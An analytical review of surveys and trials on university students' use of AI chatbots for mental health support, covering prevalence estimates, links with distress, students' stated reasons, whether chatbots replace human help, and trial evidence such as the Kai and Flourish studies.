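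Bodner's 27% is close to Bath's 25.1%, but the percentages have different bases. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). If 27% of that half use them for mental health, the share of all adults is about 13.5%, not far from KFF's 16%. The correction would be smaller for students, since most of them use AI for something.

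Reports that "one in eight" young Americans use AI for mental health also differ in whom they count. The first youth survey by McBain and colleagues gives a share of everyone aged 12 to 21. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a Pew figure for teenagers. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* draws on a survey by Surgo Health, whose press release (2026) gives the 12% as a share of young people who reported mental health struggles. The share of all young people is probably lower, since those without such struggles seem likely to use AI for support less often.

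### Age and recruitment

Use varies widely by age, which an average for all adults doesn't show. In the Mental Health UK poll, 64% of people aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, compared with 15% of those aged 55 and over. Use also rises through adolescence. In the American follow-up, the unweighted shares who had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice were about 10% at ages 12 to 14, 19% at 15 to 17, and 25% at 18 to 21. OxWell's many 11- to 13-year-olds therefore lower its figure, but by the earlier arithmetic they can't account for most of the gap.

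Recruitment probably matters a good deal too, though its effect is harder to measure. People who join commercial panels to answer questions on a screen may well be keener on AI than others their age, and quotas for age, sex and ethnicity don't correct for that. In Ueda's sample, seven in ten people had seen a mental health professional, and their odds of using AI for support were about twice those of people who never had. If the panel overrepresented people who had seen a professional, the 35% is too high. Ueda's invitation described a survey about seeking help for mental health and didn't mention AI, so it would have avoided attracting AI enthusiasts in particular but may have attracted people interested in therapy. Ueda therefore treats the result as a description of the sample, not of the country.

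The American youth surveys used panels of randomly selected households, and about half or more of the young people invited took part. Their estimates for a whole population are therefore the most trustworthy in the table, even though the surveys are among the smallest. Scimex's *Young people are using AI for mental health advice*, a press summary of the first survey, wrongly gives the ages of the whole sample as 18 to 21. This makes 13% look like the figure for young adults, which was actually 22%.

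High results from general polls are somewhat suspect for the same reason. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a December 2025 poll for George Mason University in which 53.6% of 507 American adults used chatbots for stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Stress is a broad category, but KFF's figure for American adults is only 16%. The polls also disagree on which sex uses AI more. Men used it more in the Mental Health UK poll, by 42% to 33%, while young women and girls used it much more in the American follow-up. This suggests that the surveys are reaching different people or picking up different activities, and not only defining the same habit more or less broadly.

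### Has use grown?

The gap between OxWell's 2.7% in early 2025 and the figures in the mid-thirties by the autumn mostly reflects differences in questions and samples, so it can't be read as a steep rise in use. Measuring growth requires a survey that repeats the same question with the same kind of sample, and the pair of American youth surveys comes closest to that.

The rise from 13.1% to 19.2% is a relative increase of 47%. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the announcement from the organisation that led the research, puts it at more than 40%. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), in Harvard's official newspaper, gives 60%, possibly by comparing the rounded figures "one in eight" and "one in five". Powell also gives the number of participants as 1,727, which is the number of young people the researchers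 invited. The surveys were eight or nine months apart, not the year given in most accounts.

The difference of 6.1 points is too big to be chance alone, since the margin of error on it is between three and five points, depending on how much the weighting adds. But three things changed between the surveys:

- The follow-up added "stressed" to the list of feelings. Plenty of students who would not call themselves sad, angry or nervous would say they were stressed in exam season.
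- The first survey drew on two panels and the follow-up on only one of them.
- The second sample was older, even after weighting. People aged 12 to 14 made up 30% of the first and 20% of the second. Applying the first survey's age mix to the follow-up's results lowers 19.2% by about one point.

Some growth probably remains after allowing for all this, but it does not seem to be in regular use. In the first survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, which is 8.6% of all young people. In the follow-up, 8.2% of all young people did. On these figures, the entire increase came from people who asked a chatbot for this kind of advice less than once a month. One would expect this if more people were trying it out, or if the word "stressed" had brought in more occasional users. With samples this small, the surveys could have missed a modest rise in regular use.

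There is even less evidence of growth among people of student age. Use among those aged 18 to 21 went from 22.2% to 24.1%, but the first figure came from only 147 people. The margin of error on the change is about eight points either way, so use could have risen a lot or fallen moderately. Nearly all of the measured increase was among under-18s, whose rate roughly doubled, from about 8% to 16%.

A British comparison over time may become possible, because the Youth Endowment Fund surveyed nearly 10,000 more teenagers for its 2026 reports, including *Violence and social media* (2026). If the charity repeated its question about sources of support, the change since 2025 would be much more informative than the 25% figure was, because any vagueness in the wording would affect both years. The comparison would still need some care, because Savanta had to switch to new panels partway through the 2025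 survey.

### Bath among surveys of people of student age

Bath's 25.1% is in the middle of the results for people of student age. The American figures for those aged 18 to 21, 22.2% and 24.1%, are slightly lower, as is the 18% of UK students and recent graduates in the Cibyl survey who had turned to chatbots.

Two results are much higher. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that two in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Four in five had tried an AI companion, so if the two in five refers only to those users, the figure for the whole age group is 32%. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* gives 40.4% for first-year students at Thomas More University of Applied Sciences in Belgium. But the sample was only about 180 students, all of whom were studying applied psychology and received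 course credit for taking part. Psychology students are likely to be more curious than most about how a chatbot would respond to their problems.

The best comparison is the American follow-up, which was probably done at about the same time as the Bath survey. Its figure was 24.1%, with a margin of error that puts the range at about 19% to 29%. The close match with Bath is partly luck. The American question covered any use ever, which should make its figure higher than one for the past six months. But it counted only advice sought when upset, whereas Bath also counted students who used AI to understand their mental health.

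Even so, the American figure is useful because it avoids the Bath survey's biggest weakness, a low response rate. The American survey used a randomly recruited panel, and 58% of the young people invited took part, compared with 9.1% at Bath. If British students resemble Americans of the same age, the true share at Bath is unlikely to be as low as 10%, but it could still be 20% or 30%.

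## Which students turn to chatbots, and why?

Students with worse mental health use AI for support more often than other students. The Bath researchers found this, as did several teams in North America and elsewhere, even though they asked different questions of different groups.

Cindy Liu and colleagues looked for a link between distress and using AI for mental health in the Healthy Minds Study, an annual web survey of US college students. *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health*, an announcement from Liu's employer, the hospital group Mass General Brigham, covers 675 students at two institutions in 2024–25. Of these, 18% used AI for their mental health. Students with moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidal thoughts were each about twice as likely to do so. Many students with severe depression also have severe anxiety, so the same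 people may account for several of these results. The doubling is also a rough estimate, because 18% of 675 is only about 120 students.

Yusen Zhai's team had a far larger sample, nearly 100,000 young adults, but defined AI use more broadly. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes people who had used generative AI for any health-related question, which could include one about a sprained ankle. Their odds of screening positive, meaning scoring above a cut-off on a short questionnaire, were 52% higher for anxiety and 46% higher for depression than those of other young adults.

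Researchers at Rutgers University and Harvard Medical School asked 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 about using generative AI for mental health support. According to 24 Канал's *Молодь дедалі частіше звертається до ШІ замість психологів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, 34.1% had done so at least once and 27% had done so in the past month. The recent users had 2.29 times the odds of clinically significant depressive symptoms and 1.88 times the odds of anxiety symptoms, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The earlier figures of 22.2% and 24.1% that the news report cites as evidence of a rise are a poor baseline, because McBain and colleagues got them from 18- to 21-year-olds using different questions.

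Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues studied adults who already used generative AI. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of them used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, including almost half of those with severe psychological distress. Because everyone in this comparison already used AI, the link between distress and using AI for mental health support can't come only from distressed people being more likely to use AI.

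The pattern starts before university. University of Ottawa researchers surveyed 39,761 Ontario pupils, from grade 4 to the end of school, and found that about 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. These pupils were more likely than others to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to other people.

### What the odds ratios mean

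Odds ratios are easy to misread as differences in percentages. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people who don't use AI for health questions are anxious, their odds of being anxious are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 1.52 raises this to about 0.65. To turn odds back into a percentage, divide them by one plus themselves:

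0.65 / (1 + 0.65) ≈ 39%

From a starting point of 30%, "52% higher odds" would mean a rise to 39%, rather than the 46% a reader would expect if they took it to mean 52% more people. The table applies the Florida result for anxiety (1.52) and the Rutgers–Harvard results for anxiety (1.88) and depression (2.29) to three different starting points.

| Odds ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
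|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 14% | 39% | 60% |
| 1.88 | 17% | 45% | 65% |
| 2.29 | 20% | 50% | 70% |

Anxiety and depression were common in the Florida data even among young adults who didn't ask AI about their health. About 43% of them screened positive for anxiety and about 38% for depression, compared with about 52% and 47% of those who did ask. These raw percentages give odds ratios of 1.44 for anxiety and 1.45 for depression. The published ratios, which account for age, sex, race and ethnicity, and socioeconomic status, are close to these, so adjusting for those factors seems to have made little difference to the link.

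*New Horizons in Higher Education*, a survey of 298 health-sciences undergraduates in the United Arab Emirates, reports odds ratios of only 1.022 for depression and 1.05 for anxiety as predictors of chatbot use. These are presumably for each extra point on the questionnaire, so the effects are larger than they look. Over ten points, the odds ratios would be about 1.24 and 1.63, which would make the anxiety result about as large as Florida's.

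The odds ratio is the same whether one compares AI users with non-users or distressed students with the others. Suppose that in an invented group of 1,000 students, 200 use AI for support, and that 100 of these users and 240 of the 800 non-users are distressed. Then 50% of users are distressed, against 30% of non-users, and 29% of distressed students are users, against 15% of the others. Both comparisons give an odds ratio of 2.33. A cross-sectional survey can't distinguish between "AI users are more depressed", which sounds like a warning about AI, and "depressed students use AI more", which sounds like a fact about students looking for help.

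### Does the distress come before the chatbot?

As in the Bath survey, distress may lead to AI use, result from it or share a cause with it, and more than one of these can be true. For example, a student might turn to a chatbot because they are distressed, and its replies might then make the distress worse.

The most natural explanation is that distress leads to use, and this fits what students say about themselves. Groot, Ainsworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding University Students’ Experiences of Engaging With AI and Apps*, interviewed 21 students at Bath in April and May 2023. Most saw no need for AI or wellbeing apps while they felt well, but would turn to them if their mood got worse and their usual remedies stopped working. One said that going for a run after a lecture was a better way to stay well. Another expected to stop using such a tool after a few sessions, once things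 had improved, and return to it the next time they needed it. If most students behave like this, distressed students will be more likely than others to be using chatbots at any given time, even if chatbots have no effect on mood.

These interviews can't settle the matter, though, because Groot and colleagues excluded anyone who was having treatment for a mental health condition or who scored above a cut-off for depression or anxiety. Some of the students were therefore imagining what they would do if they were struggling. One of them thought completing an exercise in an app might feel "unreachable" under stress. Typing a complaint into ChatGPT is probably easier, but the interviews covered apps and AI together, so it is hard to tell which answers apply to chatbots.

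Zhai thinks that repeatedly asking a chatbot for reassurance could reinforce health anxiety and rumination (going over the same worry again and again). Someone worried about a symptom asks about it, gets an answer, thinks of a new doubt and asks again. For instance, a student with a headache might ask whether it could be a brain tumour. The chatbot says this is very unlikely but lists some warning signs, and the student spends the evening checking for each of them. Unlike a search engine, which mostly returns links, a chatbot answers every follow-up directly and usually sounds confident.

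This could well happen to some people, but it is unlikely to explain the whole link. Suppose users in the Florida data would have had the same rate of anxiety as everyone else, 43%, if they had never asked AI about their health. Asking would then have pushed another nine in every hundred over the cut-off, or about one in six of the 57 who would otherwise have stayed below it. That would be a remarkably large effect for 2023 and 2024, when the data were collected, because these tools were still new to most people and many users had probably asked only a handful of questions. A small effect on most users, or a large one on the few who check constantly, is much more believable and would be hard to detect in the same data.

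Many things could cause both distress and AI use, including loneliness. Wonkhe reports that use in the Cibyl survey was especially high among people with no friends or poor-quality friendships. Poor sleep could also contribute to both, because a student who can't sleep is likely to feel worse the next day and is awake at hours when only a chatbot is available. Age and sex can matter too. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, which covers 20,847 people, 54% of daily AI users were aged 25 to 44, compared with 37% of everyone else, and 61% were men, compared with 48%. Researchers can adjust for age and sex because surveys nearly always record them, but they can adjust for loneliness or sleep only if they measured those too.

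Some students may also be more candid than others. Those willing to tick "nearly every day" for feeling hopeless may be more willing to admit confiding in ChatGPT, which would make the two answers correlate even if the feelings and the behaviour did not.

The main reason for the link is probably that distress leads people to use chatbots, because this assumes only that people look for help when they feel bad, as they did long before chatbots existed. *New Horizons in Higher Education* interprets its results the same way. But this is a judgement about plausibility, and Zhai and the Rutgers–Harvard researchers all leave open whether distress leads to use or use leads to distress.

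A better study would follow the same students over time, for example by asking a few hundred of them every evening for a month about their mood and whether they had talked to a chatbot. If distress leads to use, students would talk to chatbots more on bad days than on good ones. If use makes distress worse, students would feel worse the day after a bad day when they talked to a chatbot than after an equally bad day when they didn't. Comparing each student with themselves also removes the effect of lasting differences between students, such as having few friends or being frank in surveys, but not of things that change from day to day. After a break-up, a student may talk to a chatbot that night and feel worse the next day, and the chatbot would wrongly look like the cause.

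A randomised controlled trial solves that problem, but only for the effect of AI on distress. If researchers assign chatbots at random, each group will have about the same share of students who have just had a break-up. A trial cannot test whether distress leads students to use chatbots, because researchers cannot ethically assign students to be distressed. However, exams distress many students on dates known in advance, so researchers could check whether chatbot use rises as exams approach and falls afterwards.

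### The reasons students give

Convenience was the most common reason in the Rutgers–Harvard survey. Among those who had used AI for support, 58.4% said they could use it at any time, 49.6% felt that chatbots judged them less than people did, and 35.9% said it cost less than professional therapy. Cost probably matters less in Britain, where university counselling and NHS treatment are free, but a free service with a waiting list can't help a student who wants to talk that night. One respondent to the Cibyl survey had tried twice to book counselling, found no space, and received only links to the university's wellbeing page.

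Jon-Patrick Allem, who led the Rutgers–Harvard study, lists embarrassment, cost and the difficulty of getting an appointment as reasons young people turn to chatbots. Хусаинов (2026), in *Треть молодых людей обращались к чат-ботам за психологической поддержкой*, a Russian medical news report, quotes Allem's view that young people can find it awkward to admit they need help, whereas a chatbot is anonymous and always available.

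In response to a broader question in the Cibyl survey, 33% of respondents said they use an AI tool to help manage their mental health, compared with the 18% who had turned to a chatbot when they were struggling. If both are shares of all respondents, nearly half of those who use AI for their mental health did not report turning to a chatbot when they were struggling. Bath's 25.1% falls between the two figures.

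This is less surprising given how the AI users in Cibyl's survey use it. About 7% of everyone surveyed used AI to find clarity or work out steps through a difficult situation, the most common purpose, and about 6% used it to vent. Someone who asks ChatGPT to help plan a difficult week may not have been struggling. At the other extreme, nine of the 4,637 respondents described using AI to get through an acute crisis. They volunteered this in written comments, so others may have done the same without mentioning it.

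In the same comments, students wrote that they found it hard to talk or didn't want to burden anyone. The reluctance to burden others also came up in the Bath interviews, where students knew that health services were stretched and felt guilty about adding to the load. One liked that with an app "you don't feel like you're sort of wasting a GP's time". Several also felt under pressure when they took up a friend's time. With a chatbot, a student can raise the same problem repeatedly without worrying about taking up someone's time or trying their patience.

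Even a student who had been in therapy had held things back at first for fear that the therapist would judge them. But with an app, "you can be as blunt and honest as you want".

Digital tools don't remove the shame altogether. Some of the Bath students worried about a friend spotting a mental health app on their phone. One thought using the university's own app might carry more stigma than using a commercial one such as Headspace, and another thought an AI therapist would carry more stigma than a journaling app. General-purpose chatbots may appeal partly because most students have other reasons to keep ChatGPT on their phone, so a friend who sees it can't tell whether they use it for mental health support.

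Stigma might also help explain why Asian students in Liu's study had about twice the odds of using AI for their mental health. Liu and colleagues suggest that students may turn to AI when formal care feels out of reach, a pattern they saw among Asian students and those with severe depression. Groot and colleagues cite research that found stronger stigma in Eastern than in Western cultures, and suggest that people who feel it more strongly may prefer help that is easier to hide. But "Asian" covers students from very different backgrounds, many of whom grew up in the United States, and the sample came from only two institutions. Asian students could also be turning to AI because few staff at their counselling service share their language or background.

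Daswani, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT for mental health support*, surveyed 392 students at the University of British Columbia. Those who had not used ChatGPT for their mental health mostly cited privacy, inaccurate replies and the lack of human empathy. About two thirds of the sample (259 students) had used it for this purpose, far above most other estimates. The survey probably attracted users in particular because of its subject, so it is better evidence about students' reasons than about how many use ChatGPT for mental health support.

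The Bath interviewees had similar doubts. One found it frustrating when a bot didn't understand, though that was in spring 2023 and chatbots have improved a lot since. A less dated objection was that a chatbot gets only the words someone types, such as "I'm fine", whereas a GP can see a patient make a face while answering and realise that there is more to say. Students thought this mattered most in a crisis, and wanted any such tool to pass people on to a human when they got worse.

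People can only report the reasons they are aware of. If a student started talking to ChatGPT about their parents because it was already open for an essay, they probably wouldn't give that as the reason.

### Do chatbots replace people?

A chatbot replaces human help only if the student would otherwise have turned to a person. Suppose two students type the same message to a chatbot at two in the morning. If one would otherwise have phoned a sister and the other would have lain awake, only the first has replaced a person with a chatbot.

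The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, based on research with Surgo Health, describes AI as a tool, a bridge to other support or a substitute for care, depending on a young person's social support, stress, adversity and access to care. Most surveys would not distinguish a student who uses a chatbot to draft an email to the counselling service (a bridge) from one who gives up on the waiting list and talks to the chatbot every night (a substitute).

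The most direct evidence that AI replaces human support comes from people's own reports. According to *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*, from BACP, the professional body for UK counsellors and psychotherapists, 46% of young adults had used AI instead of reaching out to a real person. Nearly a third (31%) had used it instead of talking to a friend, and a fifth instead of speaking to a therapist. These numbers are large, but they include anyone who did this even once. Someone who asked a chatbot for advice one time because a friend was unavailable would count in the 31%, even if they talked to that friend often during the rest of the year. Some of the people who said they used AI instead of a therapist may not have had a therapist.

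The trends in the Cibyl survey look like chatbots replacing other sources of support on a larger scale. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who had turned to friends, partners or colleagues fell from 57% to 47%, family from 44% to 40%, and school or university medical teams from 22% to 19%, while the share who had turned to chatbots rose from almost nothing to 18%.

The sample's shift towards graduates and over-25s, which complicated the wellbeing comparison, could also explain some of this. If the 2021 sample was like the 2025 one, and graduates never used school or university medical teams, the extra graduates alone would lower the share using those teams from 22% to about 19%, which is the whole fall. The drop in turning to friends is harder to explain this way. The extra over-25s would produce that ten-point fall only if people of that age were more than 40 percentage points less likely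 than younger people to turn to friends, so some of the decline is probably real. Chatbots didn't necessarily cause it, because young people's social lives may have changed for other reasons since 2021, a year of pandemic restrictions.

The share of students who had talked to academic or teaching staff about their mental health rose from 10% to 16%, even though the later sample had more graduates, who have less contact with lecturers. This rise would be unexpected if students were simply replacing people with chatbots.

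Jim Dickinson of Wonkhe concludes that students use chatbots when people aren't available, not because they prefer them. He cites Cibyl's survey, in which 60% of respondents preferred in-person counselling and 19% preferred online counselling. But online counselling usually means talking to a human counsellor on a screen, so the answers are little evidence of whether students would choose a person over a chatbot. At British Columbia, Daswani and colleagues did ask students to compare AI with professional support. They found that 52.1% considered it similarly useful, and 23.6% thought it better in certain situations, such as when someone is hesitating to seek help. These results are more favourable to AI than Dickinson's conclusion, but many of the students sampled were AI users.

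In the Rutgers–Harvard survey, AI users were 50% more likely than non-users to seek support from friends and 63% more likely to seek it from family, according to 24 Канал. These figures are probably odds ratios, like the study's other results. In that case, if half of non-users confided in friends, 60% of users did. This is evidence that typical users haven't stopped talking to people. But people who feel terrible have more reason to talk to everybody, including chatbots, so users might still be talking to friends less than they would have without AI.

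It is also hard to reconcile with Cibyl's finding that people with no friends or poor friendships used AI most. Perhaps one group of users confides in many people, while another has nobody to tell. The average for all users would hide the second group, who are the students most likely to have only a chatbot to talk to.

The Rutgers–Harvard researchers found no statistically significant link between using chatbots and seeing a professional. This doesn't rule out the possibility that chatbots keep some people away from therapy, because users had more symptoms and so more need of it. Suppose that half of recent users and 30% of other young adults had significant depressive symptoms, in line with the odds ratio of 2.29. Suppose also that 40% of people with symptoms and 15% of people without them see a professional, whether or not they use AI. Then 27.5% of users would see a professional, compared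 with 22.5% of the others, a gap of five percentage points.

The sample of 1,500 included about 400 recent users, so the margin of error on such a difference is also about five points. The survey could easily have missed a gap of the expected size, so the result is consistent with chatbots replacing either no professional help or a fair amount of it. The result would be stronger evidence against replacement if the researchers had compared users only with non-users who had similar symptoms.

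Other surveys suggest more clearly that students use both. In the American youth follow-up, 27.7% of those who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months had used a chatbot for advice, which implies that about 17% of everyone else had. After adjusting for other differences, McBain and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.89 (95% range 1.18 to 3.03). Most of OxWell's English pupils also had other support. Again, some of this must be because unhappy people try several things at once. The difference from the Rutgers–Harvard result may also partly reflect who counts as a professional. McBain and colleagues asked about doctors, while Хусаинов describes the Rutgers–Harvard question as covering psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists, who are usually harder to get to see.

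Replacing professional help with a chatbot may be uncommon, but it may still matter a great deal to the students who do it. Daswani and colleagues say that ChatGPT's main drawbacks include making users less likely to seek professional help. MindSite News reports that about half of young users in the Surgo Health survey were neutral or negative about the support they got from AI, especially those who used it in place of professional care. This last group may have had problems that chatbots handle badly, or may have wanted a therapist and been unable to get one.

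Students who use both a counsellor and a chatbot often keep the two separate. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. A counsellor who doesn't know that a client also talks to ChatGPT can't ask what advice it has given. Zhai and the Rutgers–Harvard researchers both recommend that clinicians raise the subject themselves.

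## Does talking to a chatbot help?

Many students who use chatbots for support speak well of them. At the University of British Columbia, about half of those surveyed thought AI was as useful as professional help. Such ratings are weak evidence of any effect on mental health, because people often feel better over time whether or not they talk to a chatbot.

People tend to look for help when they feel worst. Suppose a student's anxiety score is usually about 6 out of 21, and the student opens ChatGPT in the week it reaches 12. A month later the score will probably be back near 6, whatever ChatGPT said. But the student will remember feeling better after talking to ChatGPT, and will reasonably report that it helped.

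In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a wellbeing app called Flourish to some American undergraduates and not to others. Loneliness fell over the term in both groups, probably because students were settling in and making friends. If the study had surveyed only the app's users, the whole improvement would have looked like an effect of Flourish.

Studies without a comparison group have the same weakness. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used a chatbot trained for mental health, and found that depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within 10 weeks. (The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person, and a change divided by it is an effect size called Cohen's *d*.) Some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash.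 *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, a 2023 meta-analysis of trials with comparison groups, found a short-term effect on depression of only 0.29. Some of the 0.93 was almost certainly natural recovery, but the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much, because the chatbots in the meta-analysis were older and cruder.

Students' expectations can also affect whether a chatbot seems to help. In *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*, Pinna, Galletta and colleagues (2026) asked 42 Swiss students about a chatbot they had not yet used, and 27 expected it to be helpful. Drug researchers control for this by giving some patients a dummy pill, but students know whether they have been talking to a chatbot.

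People may also rate a chatbot more highly as they become familiar with it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI model about relationships on five consecutive days. How useful and competent they found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

Relief can also be real but brief. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. That is useful on a bad evening, but it doesn't show that a student would be less lonely at the end of term. In the 2023 meta-analysis, the effects on depression and anxiety were both 0.29 at first. Over the longer term, they fell to 0.16 for depression and 0.08 for anxiety, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

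A randomised controlled trial accounts for natural recovery, because people in both groups should recover on their own at the same rate. It accounts for expectations only if the comparison group also gets something its members expect to work.

### The Kai trial

The largest trial with students, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to three groups. For 12 weeks, 336 students used a purpose-built chatbot called Kai, 331 had face-to-face group therapy, and 328 were on a waiting list.

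Kai works through WhatsApp or iMessage and combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and other therapies. It also sends morning and evening prompts, reminders and weekly summaries. The therapy groups had about 20 members each and met a clinical psychologist for 90 minutes a week.

After 12 weeks, anxiety had improved by 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, and by 2.17 points more than in group therapy. The questionnaire scores each of seven symptoms from 0 to 3, so a two-point difference is equivalent to two symptoms going from "several days" to "not at all". The difference is about 0.44 standard deviations. A randomly chosen Kai user would be less anxious than a randomly chosen student on the waiting list about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if Kai had no effect.

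Depression scores improved by 1.99 points more with Kai than on the waiting list, but Kai had no clear advantage over group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

These differences don't show which group changed. A second paper on the trial, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support*, gives average scores for 977 of the students before and after the 12 weeks:

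| Group | Anxiety (0–21, lower is better) | Depression (0–27, lower is better) | Wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 6.7 | 54.9 → 61.4 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 → 8.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 | 52.4 → 53.1 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.9 → 8.9 | 53.0 → 50.4 |

More than half of Kai's advantage on anxiety comes from the other two groups getting worse. The trial began in April 2025, and Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war that June, so students may have been under more strain than usual. If so, Kai protected its users from some of that strain, and a study of Kai users alone would have underestimated the benefit.

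Twelve weeks of group therapy with a psychologist did no more for anxiety than a waiting list, which is harder to explain. Twenty people is a lot for a therapy group, and some students found the fixed weekly meetings hard to fit in. Kai outperformed this therapy, but that is little guide to how it would compare with a treatment that worked for anxiety. The researchers also planned a second experiment comparing Kai with one-to-one counselling at the university, which would be more useful to a student choosing between a chatbot and a counsellor.

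The therapy groups are also a good example of why ratings are unreliable. Afterwards, 91.1% of members said the sessions were helpful and 87.7% said they had learned new coping strategies, although their anxiety had risen as much as it had for people on the waiting list. They were partly right, since their depression scores did better than those of people on the waiting list. But Kai users gave similar ratings (90.6% said they had learned new coping strategies) and had quite different results for anxiety.

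Some outside experts doubt that Kai's benefit is large enough to matter. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that despite the numerical improvement, it was unclear whether people felt less depressed or anxious. The averages look unimpressive, but they combine students who were very anxious with others who had little room to improve. Among those whose anxiety was in the clinical range at the start, 56.5% of Kai users had moved out of it by week 12, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list. One would normally expect more people on a waiting list to improve that much by themselves in three months, so the gap might be smaller in a calmer year.

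Students reported all these results themselves, and those with Kai knew they had been given the new treatment. About 35% of each group were missing from the follow-up three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. Among those who remained, ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports a 2.08-point difference in anxiety between the Kai and waiting-list groups, so the benefit seems to have lasted. The equal drop-out is somewhat reassuring, but different kinds of student may have left each group.

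The researchers funded the trial themselves, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025). But ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* identifies the lead researcher as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. An assistant with no connection to the company randomly assigned the participants, which removes one way for the lead researcher's job to affect the results.

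Registering a trial in advance stops researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the data. This team registered on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began, but that probably made little difference because nobody could have had 12-week results by then. A larger concern is that the abstract in *JAMA Network Open* leaves out substance use, which the registry entry lists as one of six main outcomes, with a prediction that Kai would reduce it.

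The students who sent Kai the most messages improved the most, but this doesn't show that chatting more helps more. Students who found Kai useful had more reason to keep writing, and only 61% were still active by week 12. The loneliest students wrote about twice as much as the least lonely ones and had larger reductions in anxiety. The researchers measured loneliness at the start to see who would benefit, so the result doesn't mean that Kai made anyone less lonely.

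### Flourish and two pilot studies

The students in the Flourish trial were less distressed, and the effects were smaller. Cachia and colleagues recruited 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in autumn 2024 and gave half of them the Flourish app for six weeks. The others were on a waiting list and could use their university's normal services. Flourish includes a chatbot called Sunnie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. After a short conversation, Sunnie suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone.

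By week six, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, with an effect size of 0.33. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. The researchers found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings. They think this is partly because the students were fairly well to begin with, and partly because they used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week.

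Even the positive results are somewhat fragile. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the app did nothing, is below 0.05. The team tested 12 main outcomes, and the six significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A common correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which would lower the threshold to about 0.004. None of the six would pass. Still, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 on average, so six in the app's favour are unlikely to be pure luck. But they are not six separate pieces of evidence, because a student in a good mood will tend to score well on all of them.

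Of the students with the app, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 70% of those without it. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The researchers who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that simply getting an app and some attention could account for part of the benefit, since students on the waiting list received neither.

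In a randomised trial of an AI therapy chatbot, Kuta (2026) also found no significant effect on symptoms, although users' depression and anxiety scores were somewhat better than the comparison group's.

The Safespace study was too small to test whether the chatbot worked, and Pinna and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. Counsellors at a Swiss university offered the chatbot to 100 students in spring 2024. Forty-seven accepted, 42 completed the first survey, 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to analyse, and six completed the final survey. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Safespace Research AG, the company behind the chatbot.

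The study recorded when students used a chatbot, so the timings don't rely on their memory. Use was highest late at night and early in the morning. Students also said they liked using it to reflect between counselling sessions.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of combination at a Romanian university. Nineteen students with mild to moderate symptoms started four weekly sessions of group CBT, with a chatbot to help them practise between sessions, and 17 finished. Their anxiety fell by three points, an effect size of 0.71, and their wellbeing improved by a similar amount (0.69). Changes in depression and social anxiety were not significant.

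A three-point fall is more than three times the fall among Kai users, but this study had no comparison group. The improvement could have come from the group sessions, the chatbot or the passing of a month. The chatbot may not have contributed much, because the typical student sent only about 15 messages in total. To measure its contribution, researchers would need to run the same CBT groups with and without the chatbot.

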